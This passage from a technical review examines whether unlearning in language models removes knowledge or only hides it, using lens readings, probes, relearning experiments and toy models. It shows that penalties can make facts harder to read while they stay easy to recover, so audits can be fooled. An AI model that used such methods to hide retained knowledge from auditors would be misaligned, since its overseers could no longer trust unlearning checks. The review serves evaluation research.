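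The evidence for UDS comes only from TOFU, and the 150-model comparison uses a model with 1 billion parameters. The answers are names, titles and short phrases. To apply the score to a news article or an area of biology, researchers would first have to decide which words express the knowledge, and a long explanation may not contain a single span that does.

### Can a reading predict how fast a fact returns?

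If a hidden state still contains a usable fact, a little fine-tuning should bring it back. Song and colleagues tested this on 398 publicly available unlearned models produced by eight methods. They used the accessibility score described earlier, which counts top-ten readings of the Jacobian lens in intermediate layers and is 0 for the retain model and 1 for the original. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above the retain model.

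They also checked that the lens wasn't just picking up plausible words. The signal disappeared for similar entities that the models had never seen, and it was stronger for the real answers than for matched decoys. Models with more accessible facts had lower UDS, with a rank correlation of −0.72. This agreement is encouraging because the two measures work quite differently. However, both studies use TOFU and its short answers.

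Next, they fine-tuned the unlearned models on some of the forgotten entities and measured how much the models recovered about the others. This is a good design because the fine-tuning data doesn't include the answers tested later. The table shows the rank correlations between accessibility before fine-tuning and recovery after it.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Amount recovered, all tested models | +0.35 |
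| Same, after controlling for output-based forgetting and general performance | +0.33 |
| Amount recovered, within each method | +0.45 |
| Same, with a broader set of answer tokens | +0.71 |
| Amount recovered, only models whose outputs pass a basic forgetting test | +0.18 |
| Number of training steps needed | −0.70 |

Accessibility is a fairly good predictor of how quickly a model recovers, but a weaker predictor of how much it recovers. The correlation also appears within methods, so the lens does more than identify the weaker methods. But the correlation drops to 0.18 for models that already appear to have forgotten. An auditor would most need a forecast for these models, since an output test has already exposed the others.

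The readings couldn't predict which individual facts would return. On this test, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. The Jacobian lens scored 0.504 with the scoring rule the researchers had fixed in advance, and 0.555 with the broader set of tokens. The logit lens scored 0.548. The best of six tests for training data scored 0.579, and the answer's output probability before fine-tuning scored 0.582. Adding the Jacobian readings to the output-based measures improved the prediction by only 0.0002.

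Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a route that many facts share. Fine-tuning on a few entities would then restore the route for all of those facts, and which facts return first would depend mostly on the fine-tuning. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. The comparison with the logit lens covers only individual facts, so it doesn't show whether the Jacobian step improves the forecast for whole models. The step also takes a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues needed about 14 GPU-hours to compute the Jacobian lens from 1,000 texts, compared with 0.06 for a tuned lens.

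Finally, Song and colleagues added a penalty to the unlearning loss for facts they could still read with the Jacobian lens. The table compares the resulting models with models from ordinary methods, some with low UDS (shallow) and some with high UDS (deep).

| Model | Accessibility | UDS | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| Penalty 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
| Penalty 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |
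| GradDiff, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |
| GradDiff, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.000 |
| IdkDPO | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.020 |

The penalty made the facts harder to read but easier to recover. As with Patil and colleagues' defences against the logit lens, training changed the reading without removing the knowledge. But in the ordinary GradDiff and RMU models, low accessibility and high UDS occurred alongside low recovery. The deep RMU models recovered nothing, unlike the RMU model that Łucki and colleagues restored. Song and colleagues give no general performance score for these models, however, so damage to the models might explain some of their resistance to recovery.

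UDS stayed between 0.75 and 0.78, which correctly indicated that the penalty had not erased more of the facts but did not reflect the rise of more than a third in recovery. The IdkDPO model scored only slightly higher, at 0.81, and recovered almost nothing. A patching score in this range is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model will recover, and fine-tuning the model remains the only direct way to find out.

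## At which layers does the answer disappear, and why there?

When an unlearned answer is still visible through the logit lens, it usually disappears somewhere in the last third of the network, though it has often weakened before that point. After RMU, the answer hardly appears at any layer. The best-supported explanation for pretrained language models is that fine-tuning changes how the late layers retrieve an answer but leaves most of what their MLPs store unchanged.

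### The shape of a late drop

Suppose unlearning suppresses the answer in the late layers, and a researcher applies the same lens at every layer of the original and unlearned models, always at the token where the answer begins. In both models, the answer's score should start to rise at about the same layer, reach about the same height and stay there for several layers. It should then fall before the output only in the unlearned model, apart from the small final drop that also occurs in ordinary models.

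Layer 20 is near the end of a 24-layer model but in the first half of a 48-layer one, so layers are easier to compare across models as percentages of depth. Some studies count layers from 0, which can shift these percentages by a few points.

| Finding | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| The lens starts to read correct answers in the original Zephyr-7B | 19 of 32 | 59% |
| The lens works best on facts deleted from GPT-J with ROME or MEMIT | 17 to 21 of 28 | 61% to 75% |
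| Attention raises the old answer in an edited Llama-3-8B | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Trained decoders produce the year of the stag party in Llama-2-7B | 28 of 32 | 88% |

All such layers are in the second half of the network, and several are in the last third, though researchers often call them "middle" or "intermediate". Even in the original model, the lens can read few answers at earlier layers. If it finds no answer at layer 10 of an unlearned Zephyr-7B, that isn't evidence that the fact was removed, because the original model gives the same result. The depth also depends on the reading method. For example, Guo and colleagues' probes could identify an athlete's sport in the first quarter of the network.

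The curve's height matters as well as its shape. Łucki and colleagues' results on the WMDP biology questions give a rough estimate of how much of the accuracy loss happens late in the model. In the original Zephyr-7B, the lens scored 66.2% at its best layer. The table splits each unlearned model's loss into the part already present at its own best layer and the part that occurs between that layer and the model's answers.

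| Method | Lost by the best layer | Lost after it | Share lost late |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.0 points | 20.3 points | 53% |
| NPO | 27.6 points | 9.1 points | 25% |
| RMU | 34.4 points | 1.9 points | 5% |

On this estimate, the late drop accounts for about half of the loss after DPO and a quarter after NPO. The late share may be larger, because the lens misses answers that unlearning has moved to other directions. RMU has almost no late drop because it acts many layers before the answer would form. Where the answer disappears therefore depends partly on which layers a method trains. Li and colleagues' runs with RMU at different layers also suggest this.

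### A model that outputs "forgot"

The clearest report of a late drop comes from Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*. They fine-tuned models to withhold a fact on request, which they call in-context knowledge unlearning. The user places a word such as "Paris" between two special markers and then asks where to find the Eiffel Tower. The model should output "forgot". If the markers contain "Japan" instead, it should answer the question as usual. The training loss is

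$$-\sum_{i} \log P_\theta(\text{forgot} \mid u_i, q_i) \;-\; \sum_{j} \log P_\theta(r_j \mid u_j, q_j)$$

where $u$ is the marked word, $q$ the question and $r$ the correct answer. The first sum covers questions whose answer is the marked word, and the second covers all the others.

After training on questions about real authors, Llama-2-7B output "forgot" for 85% of the new questions where that was the correct response, and it correctly answered 80% of the others. On general-knowledge questions, the figures were 92% and 43%.

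Takashiro and colleagues conclude from the logit lens that the model forms the correct answer in the middle layers, keeps it up to the final layer and only then switches to "forgot". The model certainly still has the fact, since the same weights have to produce "Paris" when the markers contain another word. The experiment can't show whether unlearning removes facts, but it shows what logit lens results look like when a model is known to have kept one.

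The prompt ends with a marker that closes the user's turn, which the model splits into several tokens. In the Eiffel Tower example, the lens shows "Paris" at one of these tokens and "forgot" at a later one, in the final layer. So the example doesn't show a single hidden state changing from "Paris" to "forgot". Averages over the general-knowledge questions show the same split. At the earlier token, the answer doesn't drop, even in the final layer. The user never sees it because the reply starts only after the last token of the prompt.

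When the marked word is "Paris", the model could also be copying it from the prompt. But the lens shows "Paris" at the earlier token even when the marked word is "Japan", so the model must have retrieved it in that case.

Takashiro and colleagues also counted the layers at which the answer was the lens's top token. By their formula, a 32-layer model could score up to 32, but the scores ranged from 0 to 0.42, which is less than one layer for every two questions. If the scores are instead averages over layers, which the formula doesn't indicate, 0.42 would mean about 13 layers. A score for the original model would help settle which reading is right, but they don't give one.

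When researchers trained only the last layer, seven of the eight scores were 0.00, which they interpreted as aggressive forgetting. But training only the last layer doesn't change the earlier hidden states, so it can't have erased the answer from them. Either the answer was never the lens's top token in those layers, or the training changed the unembedding matrix that the lens uses.

### Telling a model to avoid a concept

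An instruction can also suppress a word without any training. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states still encode a concept that the prompt tells the model not to mention. The title refers to the finding that people who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more.

The researchers tested 17 concepts, using five versions of each prompt. For the concept of a white bear, one version only asks Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment. The other four each add an instruction: to include a white bear, not to mention one, not to mention "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", or not to mention flowers. For each concept and layer, they trained a linear probe on texts with and without the concept, then compared its scores across the versions. They excluded replies that mentioned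 the concept despite an instruction not to.

The results depend on which tokens the probe reads:

| Tokens read | Layer with largest effect | No instruction | Told not to mention the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Average of all tokens | 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Tokens associated with the concept | 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

At the last token, the signal peaked in the first eighth of the network and then faded. Averaged over all tokens, it stayed high through nearly the whole network. Neither curve resembles the pattern expected from an answer that forms in the second half and disappears near the output.

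The prompt contains the word "bear", so a high score may only mean that the probe detected that word. With the probe on the concept's tokens, the score was already 0.80 at layer 0, before any attention or MLP had run, and it was the same whether the instruction was to include or omit the bear. The peak at the last token may have a similar cause. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the name, while "Include white bear in the description" ends several words later, and its score at layer 3 was only 0.37.

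The version about a large white mammal controls for this by never naming the concept. Averaged over layers, Llama's score was 0.55, compared with 0.14 without an instruction and 0.77 with an instruction to include the bear. The pattern was similar in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The name therefore can't be the only cause, but the description still contains related words. In Mistral, the effect was largest at layer 0, which contains only the vector looked up for each token, so words like "mammal" and "arctic" must have been enough to raise the score. In all three models, the effect was weakest in the middle layers.

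Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that the forbidden concept influenced the replies, which were slightly closer to it in meaning under the ban than without an instruction (0.284 against 0.275 on their similarity scale). But the instruction not to mention flowers raised this similarity further, to 0.299, so the small increase doesn't appear to come from suppressing the bear in particular.

The experiment is therefore a poor proxy for unlearning. Its prompts contain the concept or a description of it, whereas a model that has unlearned an author's genre has to retrieve the genre from its weights before a probe can find it.

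### Where an answer is complete

Before asking why an answer disappears late, it helps to know when the model has finished forming it. Kim and colleagues measured this with the grafting experiment described earlier, in which the original model's hidden states raised the retain model's accuracy by 0.39. For each token, they looked for the earliest layer from which the graft always works:

$$\ell^{*}(x) = \min\left\{\ell : \arg\max_{v}\left[\tilde{M}_{k+1:L}\big(h_k(x)\big)\right]_v = t \;\text{ for all } k \ge \ell\right\}$$

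Here $x$ is the text so far, $t$ is the next token of the answer, and $h_k(x)$ is the original model's hidden state after layer $k$. $\tilde{M}_{k+1:L}$ is the retain model's remaining layers, which turn that state into one score per vocabulary token $v$. The layer $\ell^{*}$ is called the formation–readout boundary. The original model forms the answer up to this layer, and the later layers only read it out.

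The layer at which an answer becomes readable varies widely between tokens, which makes average curves hard to interpret. Suppose half the answers in a 32-layer model become readable at layer 16 and the rest at layer 26, and that unlearning suppresses all of them at layer 28. The average curve would make it look as if answers form gradually, although each one appears suddenly. The answers that appear at layer 26 would be readable for only two layers, and a researcher who looked only at layer 20 would miss them and might conclude that unlearning had removed them.

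TULIP, the unlearning method that Kim and colleagues built on this finding, chooses a separate layer for every answer token. It has to estimate the boundary without a retain model, so it uses the earliest layer from which the answer stays the logit lens's top token. At that layer it minimises

$$\left(\frac{\langle \phi(h),\, w_t\rangle}{\lVert \phi(h)\rVert\,\lVert w_t\rVert}\right)^2$$

where $\phi(h)$ is the normalised hidden state and $w_t$ is the answer's row in the unembedding matrix. The loss is zero when the two are perpendicular. A second term keeps the hidden states for retain text close to the original at every layer.

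The researchers measured success by forget quality, the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model's output probabilities with the retain model's. A low value means the test detects a difference between the models. When the models had to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, TULIP scored 0.89 on Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.24 for NPO and 0.14 for RMU. Moving TULIP's changes to an earlier or later layer lowered its score. The researchers' explanation is that later layers can rebuild the answer if the method acts too early, while acting too late interferes with general decoding.

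One example shows what it means to leave the readout intact. When asked for the name of a geology author born in Karachi, TULIP's model gave the same wrong name as the retain model, "Anaya Jehangir". The RMU and SimNPO models still gave the correct name, "Hina Ameen".

This is good evidence that the choice of layer matters, but TULIP's loss has the same weakness as Patil and colleagues' defences against the lens. In the earlier toy model, moving the answer from the first number to the third would reduce the loss to zero without removing the answer. Kim and colleagues tested TULIP with paraphrases and rounded weights, but not with probes, trained decoders or relearning. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered forget quality from 0.89 to 0.30, possibly because a change along a single direction is too small to survive rounding.

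### Late layers that retrieve differently

Hong and colleagues offer the most direct explanation of why the drop comes late. Their explanation depends on the difference between each MLP unit's fixed output vector and the coefficient that sets how strongly the unit fires on a prompt. Suppose a unit in the toy model has the output vector (2, 0, 0) and fires with strength 1 for Madrid. Unlearning could remove the score for "Spain" either by replacing the vector, which would change what the unit stores, or by reducing the strength to 0, which would leave the vector in place.

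As described earlier, restoring the original vectors had almost no effect on the unlearned models, whereas restoring the late coefficients brought back most of the original output. The first result does not prove that unlearning left the vectors unchanged. If a unit no longer fires, its output vector has no effect, so restoring that vector would do nothing even if unlearning had changed it.

Another of their experiments largely rules out this possibility. They restored the coefficients and the attention outputs together, five layers at a time, but kept the unlearned model's own output vectors. At the best position, recovery exceeded 0.9 on their scale from 0 to 1, so the unlearned model's vectors must still work almost as well as the originals once the units fire normally.

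Recovery also starts at depths consistent with a late drop. Restoring attention alone began to help at about layer 15 of 32, where the recovery score reached at least 0.3, and the score was above 0.4 from layer 27. When the MLP coefficients were restored, recovery rose from about layer 20 and again from layer 29. Hong and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can change the output more quickly by adjusting the late coefficients than by rewriting what the MLPs store. This is plausible because few layers remain to counteract a change near the end, but they didn't track the coefficients during training to see which changed first.

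This explanation comes from real language models that had unlearned real concepts through DPO or GradDiff. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) similarly found that unlearning in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B mostly preserved the alignment between languages in the early and middle layers but altered the later layers.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

Even if the late layers adapt first, longer training might eventually change the rest of the network. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an artificial grammar. Each symbol expands into two others, so four levels produce a sequence of 16 tokens. In one version, every symbol has six possible expansions, which work like synonyms. The researchers trained small transformers on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that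 used only three of the six.

The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, whose share fell from half to almost zero. To test whether the models could still interpret them, the researchers replaced an expansion in the context with a deleted synonym and compared the resulting hidden states. The states stayed almost identical at first, and began to diverge only after orders of magnitude more training steps than the models had taken to stop producing the deleted expansions.

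Luo and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to two kinds of weight change. Their optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. After $t$ steps, a weight has moved about $\eta t$ if the steps all go the same way, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if their directions are random, because random steps partly cancel. Moving a weight by 100 times the learning rate therefore takes about 100 consistent steps or 10,000 random ones. With a learning rate one third as large, the same distance takes about 300 consistent steps or 90,000 random ones.

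The experiments matched both predictions. Across three learning rates, the time to suppression was proportional to $1/\eta$, as expected if a steady signal drives suppression. The time until the hidden states changed was proportional to $1/\eta^2$, as expected for accumulated noise. In another test, the researchers removed the pressure on deleted tokens once those tokens were improbable enough. The hidden states drifted just as before, so continued suppression can't have caused the drift.

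They found a similar delay in an eight-layer transformer trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It nearly stopped producing French well before step 100, but its hidden states for French text deteriorated only after that. Until then, the model recovered its French immediately when French text returned to the training data. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, a pretrained model for writing code, on formatting habits such as indentation and saw the separation only in some cases.

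These results describe a pattern over training time, not over layers. In the grammar experiments, the researchers read the hidden states after the final normalisation, so they can't show at which layer a forgotten answer disappears. The hidden-state test also measures whether a model understands a deleted form in its input, not whether the model can produce that form. A model could treat "automobile" and "car" alike in a prompt and still always write "car".

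The study suggests that a short unlearning run will mostly suppress an answer, and that much longer training or a higher learning rate may erode the knowledge behind it. Lee and colleagues' NPO models fit this, since their erasure score rose by 0.20 with a higher learning rate. But the same timescales may not apply to unlearning, because its losses directly penalise the answer, whereas the study's fine-tuning never penalised the deleted forms.

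### Pressure from the knowledge a model keeps

Noise isn't the only thing that could wear away a suppressed fact. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a network small enough to trace every contribution. It compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs all 16:

$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(Uh + b)$$

The encoder $E$ produces the hidden state $h$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ contains a bias for each output. Because 16 features share four dimensions, they interfere with one another. The researchers trained the network to stop outputting feature B while still outputting the others.

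A bias alone can hide a feature completely. Suppose B's score is 0.6 when B is present and −0.4 when it is absent. With a bias of −1, both totals are negative, so the output is always zero. Restoring the bias to 0 gives outputs of 0.6 and 0, so the output again shows whether B is present.

In the main experiment, the researchers kept the encoder fixed, and features A and B pointed in opposite directions in the hidden state. They measured how often B's output was higher for a random input with B than for one without it, so chance is 0.5. Suppression lowered this score to 0.505, and restoring the one bias raised it to 0.815. Recovery was incomplete because equal amounts of A and B cancel in the hidden state.

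The encoder did not change here because the researchers had frozen it. When they let it train at the same rate as the rest of the network, B's vector in the encoder shrank from length 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501).

To find the cause, they took networks in which they had already suppressed B and trained them further with different parts of the loss:

| Further training | Length of B's vector |
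|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B always zero in the inputs | 0.2000 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 |

Almost all the erosion came from the loss on the other outputs. B's contribution disturbs their predictions, so training removes it. The loss on B's own output reduced the vector only slightly, since training can suppress that output while leaving the vector in the hidden state. This fits the idea that suppressing an answer does little to change the earlier layers directly, and it suggests that training on the retain set might sometimes do more to erase a fact than training on the forget set.

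Some of B remained even after training on the other outputs. A linear probe scored 0.508, but a more flexible classifier based on decision trees scored 0.718, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding a small amount of noise to the hidden state reduced the decision-tree score to 0.506.

Samanta and colleagues state that their results don't establish that the same process occurs in language models. In their network, B is also statistically independent of the other features, whereas a fact about an author is related to much of what a language model should keep. If the related facts use the same directions in the hidden states as the forgotten fact, training on the retain set could protect the forgotten fact instead of eroding it.
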